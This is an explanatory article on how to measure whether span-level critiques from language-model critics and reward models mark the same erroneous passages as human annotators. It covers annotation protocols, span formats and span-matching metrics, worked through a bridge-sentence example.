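# Measuring whether span-level critiques locate the real errors in model outputs

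## What a span-level critique claims and what it means to locate an error

A span-level critique assesses a text by tying each complaint to a particular stretch of it. For example, a teacher might underline three words of an essay and write "wrong date" beside them. Language models, the programs that generate text in chatbots and translation services, can also write such critiques, and developers use these critiques to grade translations and train other models. Both uses depend on the critiques marking the words that are actually wrong. Researchers test this by comparing the passages a model marks with those that people marked in the same text.

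### Reward models and other critics

A reward model scores another model's outputs during training. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses that people have ranked, and it then gives each new response a single score. Reinforcement learning uses these scores to adjust the generating model (the policy) so that high-scoring responses become more likely. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) explains that this kind of training relies on judgments of complete responses because whether a response is useful often depends on its context.

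A single score for a whole response doesn't show where an error is. If a 200-word answer contains one wrong date, the low score applies to all 200 words. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes how, when every token (a word or piece of a word) shares one training signal, the penalty for an error spreads over the whole response and credit for other qualities can outweigh it.

Some reward models also give reasons in words. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses a prompt template that requires a brief summary of the reasoning and then a choice between two responses. The summary may well mention the wrong date, but the required format doesn't link it to a specific place in the response. The critiques in *Critique-GRPO* (2025) range from the single sentence "The generated solution is incorrect" to a step-by-step evaluation of the solution.

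A critic here is any model that marks faulty passages in a text. Some reward models do this, and so can a general-purpose language model with suitable instructions. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), four such language models, including GPT-5.2, listed the error spans in translations and gave each span an error type and a severity. A flagged span is a passage that the critic marks as wrong. A reference span is a passage that human annotators marked as wrong, and it serves as the standard of comparison. A localization score is any number that measures how well the flagged spans agree with the reference spans.

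### An example with two errors

According to a source document, a bridge opened in 1934, and the state and tolls paid for it. A model that has read the document writes:

> The bridge opened in 1932 and was paid entirely by tolls.

A human annotator and a critic each mark what they consider wrong.

| Marked by | Text | Position | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | "1932" | [21,25) | major |
| Human | "entirely by tolls" | [39,56) | minor |
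| Critic | "opened in 1932" | [11,25) | major |
| Critic | "entirely" | [39,47) | minor |
| Critic | "The bridge" | [0,10) | minor |

Character positions start at zero, and spaces count as characters. A span includes its start position but not its end position, so [21,25) covers characters 21 to 24 and has a length of 25 − 21 = 4. Severity is how serious the annotator or critic judges an error to be.

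Most readers would probably conclude that the critic found both errors and raised one false alarm. They would be counting spans as matches even though none of the critic's spans has the same boundaries as a human span. A matching rule must specify when a flagged span and a reference span count as the same error.

### How a misplaced span changes training

A mark that runs two words too far does little harm if people only read the critique, but it matters more when a program acts on the mark. *TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that uses such marks. Its reward model writes a prose critique, then lists the good and poor spans separately, quoting each exactly from the response. The model learned to do this from examples written by GPT-4o, a larger model.

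A program then locates each quotation in the response and works out which of the policy's tokens it covers. Every token in a good span receives a reward of +1, every token in a poor span receives −1, and all other tokens receive 0. If δ<sub>t</sub> is the reward of token number t, the basic update to the policy is

$$g = \sum_t \delta_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π is the probability that the policy, with parameters θ, assigns to token y<sub>t</sub> after the prompt x and the tokens before it. The gradient ∇ is the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. A reward of +1 moves the policy in that direction, −1 moves it in the opposite direction, and 0 contributes nothing.

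With the critic's spans for the bridge sentence, "1932" and "entirely" correctly receive −1, but so do "The bridge" and "opened in", which are not errors. The words "by tolls" receive 0, although the human included them in the second error. A token in a flagged span receives the same penalty regardless of the complaint's severity.

A misplaced span also affects the training signal for words outside it. Wang and colleagues feed the rewards into proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which credits each token with part of the rewards that come after it. In their simplified analysis, a later reward shrinks by a factor of about 0.95 for each token of distance. If the critic wrongly places a −1 ten tokens after a given token, that token's signal changes by about −0.60 (0.95 to the tenth power, times −1). The full algorithm also adjusts these signals by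 the expected reward, but they still depend on where the critic places the −1.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving different weights to the tokens inside a span. One version gave full rewards only to nouns and verbs, and another gave more to the first tokens than to the last. Both produced worse summaries than equal weights on that dataset, but equal weights leave the method with no protection against a span that is too wide.

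The developers illustrate the benefit with a programming task in which a function must test two strings of parentheses in both orders. An ordinary reward model gave the faulty program a score of −2, and after several updates the policy still left out the necessary checks. The span-level reward model quoted the faulty loop and named the missing checks. After a single update, the policy rewrote only those lines, and the new function passed all its tests. This is one case that the developers selected, so it can show how the mechanism works but gives little evidence of how often it works.

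Other training methods also depend on location. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes VPPO, in which a reward model finds the first incorrect step of a failed solution, and training rewards the steps before it and penalizes the rest. If the model places the first error three steps too late, training rewards three steps that it should have penalized. In *Video-FLAIR* (2026), a method for reasoning about video, a verifier gives each span a value between −1 and 1. Doubtful spans can therefore receive weaker penalties, but the value still applies to whatever tokens the span covers.

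### Four questions that one score can blur

A span-level critique answers several questions at once, and a critic can be right about one and wrong about another.

*Is there an error?* A critic that flagged only "The bridge" would be right that the sentence contains an error. Some training rewards little more than detecting that an error exists. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) had no reference critiques for single reasoning steps, so it rewarded the critic when its verdict matched the correctness of the final answer. A critic can earn that reward while blaming the wrong step.

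Localization is the question of where the error is. It assumes that the error has a place in the text, which is less obvious when the error is an omission.

A critique can also state how serious an error is. For example, a critic can mark exactly "1932" and call the error minor. Some scores combine severity with location. The character-overlap score in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* gives full credit where the marked text and severity both agree, and partial credit where only the text does. A middling score can therefore come from a critic that misses errors or from one that finds them but misjudges their severity.

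A critique can mark the right span but explain the error incorrectly. For example, a critic could mark "1932" and say that the bridge never opened. Comparing positions would not reveal the false explanation. *EnGRICH* (2026) treats reasons separately from verdicts. It uses a language model to split each critique into single claims, each with a supporting quotation from the critique, so that the claims can be compared by meaning. The model is instructed not to infer a reason from the final verdict.

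A critique can mark text that doesn't contain the problem it describes. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the critique faults a summary for omitting a character's worry that a manuscript may be rejected, but the poor spans are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". The omission itself can't be marked because the summary has no words for it. Under the annotation instructions, a poor span may be accurate text that is merely less important than something else the summary could have included. The instructions also call for at most two poor spans per summary, so some errors may go unmarked.

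### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose people marked 10 errors in a set of outputs and a critic flagged 8 spans. Under some matching rule, 6 of the flagged spans match 6 different marked errors. The other 2 spans are false alarms, and the critic missed 4 errors.

Span precision is the share of flagged spans that agrees with the reference: 6 / 8 = 0.75. Span recall is the share of reference spans that the critic found: 6 / 10 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

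$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

Researchers can apply the same definitions to amounts of marked text instead of whole spans, and the results then usually differ.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A critic that correctly flagged only one of ten errors would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.10. The ordinary average would be 0.55, but F1 is 0.18. Human annotators can also have much higher precision than recall. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) compared the marks of annotators from an evaluation campaign with those of expert linguists on English–Russian translations. The campaign annotators had a precision of 61.9 percent and a recall of 12.3 percent, for an F1 of 20.6 percent. Most of what they marked matched the experts' marks, but they missed most of the errors the experts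 found.

Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the use. Wang and colleagues put precision first because "false-signed rewards directly corrupt gradients", while a missed token only makes the training signal sparser. That argument is sound for their method, but recall matters more to someone who wants a critic to find every factual error before a text is printed. An F1 score weighs both equally, so it is worth reporting precision and recall beside it.

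### MQM and ESA

The reference spans have to come from people, and machine translation has two established protocols for collecting them. Popov and colleagues call both "de facto gold standards" at WMT, the annual machine translation conference that runs campaigns to compare translation systems.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a general framework with a hierarchy of error types, which users adapt to their purpose. It came out of two European research projects that ran between 2012 and 2018. In the version used in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), professional translators read each segment in the context of its document and highlight the errors. They give each error a category, such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and a severity. Major errors are actual mistakes of translation or grammar, minor errors are smaller imperfections, and neutral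 marks record purely subjective opinions. The translators mark at most five errors per segment, choosing the most severe if there are more.

A formula then turns the marks into a penalty, generally 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. The human spans in the bridge sentence would give it a penalty of 6. A critic that marked "The bridge" as a major error and "opened" as a minor one would also give it a 6, even though those words are correct. Agreement about overall quality is therefore no evidence that a critic finds the errors.

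*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced ESA, a protocol that keeps MQM's spans and two severities, minor and major, but drops its error categories. After marking the errors, the annotator gives the whole segment a score from 0 to 100. Annotators need no training in MQM's error types and work faster. In an English–German trial, the typical annotator spent 34 seconds on a paragraph, against 49 seconds with MQM. However, ESA is less useful for testing a critic's explanations, because its spans record where an error is and how serious it is, but not what is wrong. MQM supplies at least a category.

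How closely a span fits its error depends on the instructions as much as on the protocol. Kocmi and colleagues told their annotators, including those using MQM, that highlighting the word or the "rough area" was enough. Annotators using the MQM guidelines in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) were told to be "as fine-grained as possible". Two careful annotators given these different instructions could mark quite different boundaries for the same error.

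Some errors have no single place to mark. Kocmi and colleagues show a German translation in which a wrongly chosen verb also makes the auxiliary verb wrong, and the annotator marked this one mistake in two places. For omissions, their interface adds a "[MISSING]" tag that annotators can mark in place of the absent words. The bridge sentence is a milder case, since it leaves out the state's contribution and an annotator could reasonably mark "entirely", "entirely by tolls" or the "[MISSING]" tag.

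## Preparing the human error spans and the critic's spans

Researchers have to prepare both sets of marks before they can list them as character positions in the same sentence, as in the bridge example. People can highlight errors in an interface that records the positions, but researchers have to decide who does the marking and how much text each mark should cover. A language model critic produces only text, so a program has to work out which characters each criticism refers to.

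### Who marks the errors

Reference spans should come from annotators who can recognize the errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied CriticGPT, a critic OpenAI trained to find bugs in code. The contractors who reviewed the same code had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer, but they caught far fewer inserted bugs than the models did, partly because some didn't know the libraries involved. If their marks had served as the reference, many of the critic's correct flags would have counted as false alarms.

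Annotators should also mark errors before they see the critique. In some of McAleese and colleagues' tasks, contractors started from a review the critic had already filled in. They often kept or deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own. A reference made this way would tend to lack the errors the critic missed, so the critic's recall would look better than it is.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* describes a safer order, in which professional translators and linguists first marked 25 segments in each of nine languages, and the researchers then compared these marks with the models' as a sanity check. Such a check can uncover annotation mistakes, but any correction it prompts moves the reference toward the models under test, so it's worth keeping the original marks and reporting scores against both versions.

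The annotators in that study also wrote a minimally corrected translation, which helps when a span is ambiguous. If someone marks "entirely by tolls" and changes it to "partly by tolls", the correction shows that only "entirely" was wrong. However, each language had a single annotator, so the study couldn't measure how much annotators agree. Measuring agreement requires a second person to mark at least some of the outputs independently.

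### What the guidelines should settle

The guidelines must define how far a span extends. In the bridge sentence, the smallest wrong phrase is "1932" (4 characters), and the whole faulty claim is "The bridge opened in 1932" (25 characters). If the annotator marks the phrase and the critic marks the claim, only 4 / 25 = 16 percent of the critic's marked text matches the reference, although both found the same error. The critic should therefore receive the same instruction as the annotators. The smallest phrase is usually better if the spans will guide training, because a method like TEXT2GRAD penalizes every token in a poor span.

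Critics may need a firm instruction to mark only the error itself. In *Tagged Span Annotation for Detecting Translation Errors in Reasoning LLMs*, Yeom, Ryu and colleagues (2025) noticed that their model tended to mark more than the actual error. They told it to tag only the shortest span covering the core error, and to flag an error only when it was confident. Precision rose from 21.99 to 27.34 percent, while recall fell from 38.19 to 32.27 percent. They tested the two instructions together, so the result doesn't show how much of the change came from shorter spans.

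Repeated errors also need a rule. Suppose an answer gives the same wrong date three times. If the annotator marks only the first mention and the critic marks all three, two of the critic's correct flags count as false alarms. The guidelines can ask for every occurrence, or the researchers can merge spans with identical text before scoring. One measure in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* removes duplicate spans with the same text from both the human's and the critic's sets. But this also merges separate errors that happen to involve the same word.

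Errors can overlap, for example when a mistranslated phrase contains a misspelled word. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) describes translation data from WMT in which spans could not overlap, although they could begin or end inside a word. In *Rubric-as-Experts*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) let their translation critic produce overlapping spans and merge them afterwards. Merging doesn't affect a score that checks only whether each character is marked, but a score based on the number of spans will count two merged spans as one. The same overlap rule should apply to the human spans and the critic's spans.

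An output without errors needs a record with an empty list of spans, to distinguish it from an unannotated output. These outputs belong in the test set because they show how often a critic flags correct work. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests language models as reviewers of hardware designs, twelve models rejected about a fifth of the correct designs. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) used 867 translations that all contained errors. That set was reasonable for comparing output formats, but it can't show how a critic treats a flawless translation.

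Different guidelines can make two test sets hard to compare. The WMT (2025) error-span task took its reference spans from MQM for two language pairs and from ESA for the other thirteen. Annotators' habits also differ under a single protocol. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, trained a translation critic called GemSpanEval on MQM spans from earlier WMT campaigns. On Japanese–Chinese translations from 2024, its F1 was 25.28 percent, lower than the 28.42 percent that the underlying model, Gemma 3, scored without that training. Juraska and colleagues think this is because the task depends heavily on the annotators' behavior, which varies between years and languages.

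### Omissions and other errors without a location

Annotators who use ESA can mark an omission with the "[MISSING]" tag, but a critic's output needs an equivalent.

WMT (2026) gives omissions a separate field. For each translation, the critic lists its error spans and then states whether there is no omission, a minor one or a major one. A valid span must contain at least one character, so critics can't use an empty span to show where something is missing. The field is easy to compare with a human judgment, but it doesn't record where the omissions are or how many there are. For example, a translation missing one important sentence and one missing three would both be marked "major".

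Other formats keep more information. Yeom and colleagues have the critic put an empty pair of tags where the missing words belong. GemSpanEval instead quotes the omitted words from the source text, which identifies the missing content but not its place in the translation.

Semin and colleagues studied missing words in learners' English and marked each gap in their reference as a span of length zero. A model can't report an empty span by quoting it, so they asked for the word just before the gap, and a program moved the position to the end of that word. Each gap counts as one unit in the score, and two gaps match only if they are at exactly the same position. This rule is strict for the bridge sentence, where one annotator might add "the state and" before "tolls" and another might add "and the state" after it.

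Scoring can ignore omissions even when the format records them. According to Yeom and colleagues, the official WMT scoring program did this in 2025, so finding an omission didn't improve a critic's score. The simplest solution is to report separately how many omissions people marked and how many of those the critic also found. The guidelines should also cover other awkward cases explicitly, such as whether to mark one or both of two sentences that contradict each other.

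### Errors inserted at known places

Finding natural errors takes a lot of skilled work. The alternative is to insert an error into a text and use its location as the reference span. That location is certain, but the inserted error may be unlike the ones that models make, and any errors already in the text remain unmarked.

Span-ACES is an example from machine translation. It adds error spans to *ACES* (2022), a set of 36,476 examples that covers 146 language pairs and 68 kinds of difficulty. Each example has a human reference translation, a good translation and an incorrect translation with one targeted error. The developers created some parts of ACES automatically and others by hand. The error spans in the incorrect translations were also marked partly automatically and partly by hand, as Moghe (2024) describes in *Segment-level Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics*.

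Span-ACES marks only the targeted error, so a critic can lose precision by correctly flagging other errors. If an incorrect translation contains the targeted error and two others, a critic that flags all three has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/3. Recall on inserted errors is therefore easier to interpret than precision.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* describes a repair that moves a known error into the human reference translation, which should contain fewer unmarked errors. The researchers looked for a single difference between the good translation and the incorrect one, such as "1934" against "1932", and made the same change at the corresponding place in the reference. They discarded examples with several differences or no clear corresponding place, leaving 1,407. To check the result, they had 178 of the new examples judged sound or unsound,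 both manually and by GPT-5.2, and the two verdicts matched on 165. This agreement doesn't show how many examples passed.

McAleese and colleagues had contractors add subtle bugs to code in ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The researchers also gave the contractors access to a critic and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs subtler, but it also means the test favors critics whose blind spots differ from those of the critic the contractors used.

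The critiques in that study attach each comment to a quotation from the code. However, the main measure was a rating from 1 to 7 for whether a critique had caught the known bug, so a critic could score well by attaching a correct explanation to the wrong line. Contractors also tended to rate critiques based on their own bug descriptions higher than independent raters did, so the person who inserts an error shouldn't be the only one to judge whether a critic has found it.

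The study also included natural bugs that people had already caught in ChatGPT's answers. These were usually easier for people to spot than the inserted bugs and less severe on average, partly because a natural bug could enter the set only if someone had noticed it. A reference made of natural errors has the same bias toward easy errors whenever the annotators miss the difficult ones.

Other studies of code found that inserted errors were easier to detect. *RTLReviewBench* compared two kinds of bugs in the same hardware designs. The twelve models missed 28 of 504 bugs that language models had made when writing the designs, but only 9 of 504 that came from small mechanical changes, such as swapping an operator. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a test of automated code review, F1 fell from 0.847 to 0.066 when only real bugs were included. This drop is weaker evidence about the effect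 of insertion than the comparison within the same designs, because real bugs may differ from inserted ones in many other ways, including the size of the surrounding code change. Both studies measured bug detection in code, and the gap may be different for marking errors in ordinary text.

Researchers can try to make inserted errors more typical. *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (2026) describes a program that inserts errors in proportion to how often students make them. Most kinds of error came within 2 percentage points of their natural frequency among 16,000 faulty programs, but errors with the "cut", a command that stops Prolog from searching for further solutions, fell from 6.93 to 1.30 percent. *BuggyMLE* (2026) instead rates the realism of each inserted bug from 1 (obvious sabotage) to 5 (resembles an honest mistake). Such ratings let researchers check whether a critic's score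 depends on the unrealistic cases.

People sometimes can't tell inserted errors from natural ones. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 experienced Python programmers labeled bugs as real or synthetic and were right 55 percent of the time, slightly better than guessing. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also found no evidence that experts could reliably identify its inserted bugs. Inserted errors that look natural to people may still be easier for a model to find, so it seems best to base the main score on natural errors and use inserted ones as a separate test of recall.

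### From the critic's words to character positions

A critic can point to an error in three main ways. Each has its own typical failure, illustrated here with the wrong date in the bridge sentence.

| Format | What the critic writes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted text | "1932" | The quotation occurs twice or differs from the text |
| Start and end indices | [21,25) | The model miscounts |
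| Tags in a copy of the text | `The bridge opened in <v0>1932</v0> and was paid entirely by tolls.` | The copy differs from the original |

**Quotations.** A program can find a quotation by searching the text, but the search may give more than one result. In the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 and the ferry closed in 1932 too", the quotation "1932" could refer to [21,25) or [50,54). A program that always takes the first result would be right if only the bridge's date is wrong, but not if the error is in the ferry's date.

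GemSpanEval solves this with context. It lists the errors it finds in JSON, a standard text format with named fields, and gives each one a quotation, a severity and a category. If the quotation isn't unique, it adds a longer passage that contains the quotation. In the training data, the developers extended this passage on each side, one word at a time, or one character at a time in Chinese and Japanese, until it occurred only once. For the bridge's date, "in 1932 and" is enough to identify the right place.

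In the English–German data from WMT 2024, 21 percent of the error spans were not unique, yet Juraska and colleagues report that context improved F1 by only 0.08 points out of 100. They used a character-overlap score, to which ambiguous spans contribute little because they tend to be short words or punctuation marks. A score that counts each span equally could be much more sensitive to ambiguous spans.

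Another remedy is to ask the critic for the occurrence number, such as the second "1932". Semin and colleagues tried this on an artificial task with many repeated phrases, and it raised GPT-5-mini's F1 from 48.4 to 76.4 percent. On translation errors, where most spans were unique, F1 rose only from 12.1 to 12.3 percent.

Language models also tend to make small corrections to text they quote. In one example from Semin and colleagues, the text contained "Saint - Gaudens" with spaces around the hyphen, and the model wrote "Saint-Gaudens", so the search found nothing. A search that accepts small differences can recover some of these cases, but it may select the wrong passage. Their method, LogitMatch, prevents the problem while the model is writing. The first token of a quotation must occur in the text, and after that the model can only continue with the text that follows or close the quotation.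 With Qwen3-8B, LogitMatch raised F1 for grammatical errors from 12.1 to 17.4 percent on texts with unusual spacing, but it made almost no difference for translation errors. It requires access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide, and it can't tell identical passages apart.

Indices are short and, if they are correct, unambiguous. However, language models process tokens rather than single characters, and they often miscount. In a Czech translation, Gemma 4 gave a span that began two letters into one word and ended after the first letter of another. With position numbers inserted before each word of the input, it marked two complete words. For GPT-5-mini, these numbers raised F1 on translation errors from 8.0 to 11.3 percent, still slightly below the scores for quotations and tags. The prompt must also state whether counting starts at zero and whether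 the end position is included, since a misunderstanding shifts every span.

In tagged span annotation, which Yeom and colleagues propose, the critic copies the whole translation and puts a numbered pair of tags around each error. It then lists the severity and category for each number. The tags show which occurrence of a word is wrong, so the critic doesn't have to count.

They compared the three formats with otherwise identical prompts. The scores are character-overlap F1 in percent, averaged over six language pairs.

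| Model | Quotations | Indices | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 19.70 | 22.57 | 27.05 |
| o4-mini | 17.42 | 18.13 | 21.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.16 | 13.46 | 20.03 |

Tags clearly helped o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer, but not GPT-4.1. As a result, o3 looks worse than GPT-4.1 with quotations but much better with tags. Since the best format depends on the model, researchers should choose it on separate data before the test.

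Tags make the response longer, because the critic must reproduce the entire text. Semin and colleagues give formulas for response length in each format. For their average translation, with 250 characters and about two errors, the formulas give roughly 312 characters for tags, 107 for quotations and 37 for indices. The model may also change the text as it copies. To recover a misplaced tag, their program removes the tags and uses the length of the preceding copy to estimate where the span should be. If the words at that position don't match, it searches the whole text and takes the closest occurrence.

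### Spans without a position

Some flagged spans will remain that no program can place, and how researchers score them can greatly affect the results. In the earlier example, which had 10 marked errors, 6 of the 8 flagged spans were correct. Suppose 2 of those 6 contain inexact quotations that the program can't find.

| Treatment | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place them by hand | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 0.67 |
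| Count them as false alarms | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Leave them out | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 0.50 |

One measure in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* uses the second treatment. A span without a position counts as a false alarm, and the error it was meant to mark counts as missed. This is fair when testing a complete system, because a training program couldn't use that span either. Leaving such spans out is harder to justify, since a critic could then improve its precision by misquoting the text whenever it was wrong.

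Sometimes a program can't read the critic's response at all. Yeom and colleagues tested GEMBA, an existing prompt for finding translation errors, and the model often added explanations that broke the required format. Its average F1 rose from 2.71 to 16.50 percent after they told it to leave out the explanations. Judged by the first score alone, the critic would have seemed hardly able to locate errors.

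An unreadable response should also not silently become an empty list of spans. An empty list means the critic found no errors, so a failed response to a flawless text would count as a correct judgment. Juraska and colleagues replaced invalid responses from GemSpanEval with the output of an earlier version of the model, so their submission's score describes a combination of two critics.

Semin and colleagues report separate rates for responses that their program couldn't read and for quotations that it couldn't find. Every localization score should come with these two rates, the number of spans that matched several places, and the number found only by a looser search. It should also come with an explanation of how the score counts each group.

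## Matching spans whose boundaries differ

None of the critic's flags in the bridge sentence has the same boundaries as a human span. Depending on the matching rule, the critic's F1 can be anything from 0 to 0.80. Two of its three flags overlap a human span:

| Flagged span | Reference span | Shared characters | Length of flag | Length of reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "opened in 1932" | "1932" | 4 | 14 | 4 |
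| "entirely" | "entirely by tolls" | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| "The bridge" | none | 0 | 10 | – |

In the formulas below, *f* is a flagged span and *r* is a reference span. Their lengths in characters are |*f*| and |*r*|, and they share |*f* ∩ *r*| characters. The critic flagged *n*<sub>f</sub> = 3 spans, and the human marked *n*<sub>r</sub> = 2 reference spans.

### Rules that count matched spans

The simplest rules give a yes-or-no verdict on each pair of spans and count the matches. With one-to-one matching, each span can belong to only one pair. If there are *m* matched pairs, then

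$$P = \frac{m}{n_f}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{n_r}$$

where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, compare several such rules for translation errors. They set precision to 1 if the critic flags nothing and recall to 1 if there are no reference spans, so a critic that leaves a flawless translation unmarked has an F1 of 1.

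**Exact match** requires the same start and end. No pair in the bridge sentence qualifies, so *m* = 0 and F1 is 0. A near miss counts as two errors, because the flag is a false alarm and the reference span is missed. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a paper on extracting passages from research papers, gives the example of a system that marks a stretch of 100 characters. Its precision is 0.9 and its recall is 1 when counted in words, but both are 0 under exact match.

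**Any overlap** accepts a pair if the spans share at least a minimum number of characters, usually one. Both overlapping pairs qualify, so *m* = 2:

$$P = \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.67, \qquad R = \frac{2}{2} = 1, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 1}{0.67 + 1} = 0.80$$

This agrees with most readers' likely impression of the critic, but the rule ignores how much of each flag is wrong text.

**Intersection over union (IoU)** divides the length that two spans share by the length they cover together:

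$$\mathrm{IoU}(f, r) = \frac{|f \cap r|}{|f \cup r|}$$

The date pair has an IoU of 4 / 14 ≈ 0.29, and the tolls pair has 8 / 17 ≈ 0.47. A pair matches if its IoU reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, neither pair matches and F1 is 0. At 0.25, both match and F1 is 0.80, the same as when any overlap counts as a match.

There is no standard IoU threshold. *CondRelBench* (2026), a test of extracting relations from text, uses 0.5 to compare its annotators but 0.3 to score models on medical abstracts and Reddit posts, where spans tend to be longer and less regular. *JuICE* (2026), which tests whether models can find cultural errors, uses 0.2. Its developers chose this value by comparing IoU with judgments of whether two spans referred to the same issue.

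The score also depends on the unit of length, which is words or tokens in both of those tests. In words, "opened in 1932" and "1932" share one word out of three, as do "entirely" and "entirely by tolls", so each pair has an IoU of 0.33. With a threshold of 0.3, the critic's F1 is 0.80 if length is counted in words and 0.40 if it is counted in characters. Perrella and colleagues prefer characters because they don't depend on how a program divides text into words, which is difficult in Chinese and Japanese. The disadvantage is that long words carry more weight.

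Other threshold rules compare the overlap with the length of one or both spans. *HIMATE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) requires the overlap to reach a set share of both. For example, "go back to the lab" and "back to the lab tomorrow" have five words each and share four, so the overlap is 80 percent of both spans, while their IoU is 4 / 6 ≈ 0.67. The paper reports results at several thresholds, and its translation critic beat two others at all of them, so the critic's lead didn't depend on choosing a favorable threshold. However, the matching program looks for shared words without checking their positions, so a flag on the wrong occurrence of a repeated word could count as a match.

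*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* uses a more lenient measure, the overlap coefficient, which divides the overlap by the length of the shorter span. In one of its examples, the human span is [811,871) and the model's span is [805,845). They share 34 characters, and the shorter span has 40, so the coefficient is 0.85 and the pair passes the threshold of 0.8. The pair's IoU is 34 / 66 ≈ 0.52. The coefficient is 1 whenever one span lies inside the other, however much their lengths differ. Both pairs in the bridge sentence would match.

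### Rules that measure shared text

A **character-overlap score** dispenses with pairs. It pools all the characters that the critic marked and all those that the human marked:

$$P = \frac{\text{characters both marked}}{\text{characters the critic marked}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{characters both marked}}{\text{characters the human marked}}$$

The critic marked 14 + 8 + 10 = 32 characters, the human marked 4 + 17 = 21, and they have 4 + 8 = 12 in common. Precision is 12 / 32 ≈ 0.38, recall is 12 / 21 ≈ 0.57, and F1 is 0.45.

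This score has two versions, which differ only if one side's spans overlap each other. As Perrella and colleagues explain, the WMT tasks of 2023 and 2024 counted each marked character once, while the 2025 task counted it once for every span that covered it. If the critic flagged "1932" a second time, say for its style, precision would stay the same under the older version but fall to 12 / 36 ≈ 0.33 under the 2025 version, which would count 36 marked characters.

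**Match with partial overlap and partial credit (MPP)** is the rule Perrella and colleagues recommend. It pairs spans one to one, as the counting rules do, but each pair earns credit for the share of text it has in common. If *M* is the set of matched pairs,

$$P = \frac{1}{n_f} \sum_{(f,r) \in M} \frac{|f \cap r|}{|f|}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{n_r} \sum_{(f,r) \in M} \frac{|f \cap r|}{|r|}$$

For precision, the date flag earns 4 / 14 because only four of its characters are in the reference span. The flag on "entirely" earns 8 / 8, and "The bridge" earns nothing:

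$$P = \frac{0.29 + 1 + 0}{3} \approx 0.43$$

For recall, the critic covered all of "1932" and 8 of the 17 characters in "entirely by tolls":

$$R = \frac{1 + 0.47}{2} \approx 0.74$$

F1 is 0.54. Unlike the character-overlap score, MPP measures each pair separately and averages the results, so every flag counts equally in precision and every human span counts equally in recall.

### A rule based on containment

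Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, propose **Span Coverage F1** for hallucination detection, where a model's text contains claims that the evidence doesn't support. Annotators may mark a whole unsupported claim when a shorter phrase inside it would do. A flag on that phrase seems correct, so the rule accepts any flag that lies entirely inside a reference span:

$$P = \frac{\text{flags that lie inside a reference span}}{n_f}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{reference spans that contain a flag}}{n_r}$$

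The critic's flag "entirely" counts as a match because it lies inside the human's span, "entirely by tolls". The date flag doesn't count because it begins before the human's span, "1932". Precision is therefore 1 / 3, recall is 1 / 2, and F1 is 0.40. The critic's span must lie inside the human's, so if the critic had marked "entirely by tolls" and the human only "entirely", that flag would have failed too.

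The results for the bridge sentence are:

| Matching rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any overlap, one to one | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| IoU of at least 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IoU of at least 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Character overlap | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| MPP | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

An F1 of 0.80 from one publication and 0.45 from another could thus describe the same critic on the same text.

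### What happens when flags get longer

Matching rules are difficult to test because nobody knows the correct ranking of critics. Perrella and colleagues therefore made critics worse on purpose and recorded whether their scores fell. Four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 235b, flagged errors in translations from the MQM test sets of 2022 to 2024. A program then extended every flag by adding more and more characters at both ends. The extended flags were centered on the same places but located the errors less precisely.

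Exact-match F1 dropped to almost zero after a small extension of the flags. MPP fell gradually as the flags grew. Any-overlap F1 rose, because a longer flag is more likely to touch a reference span.

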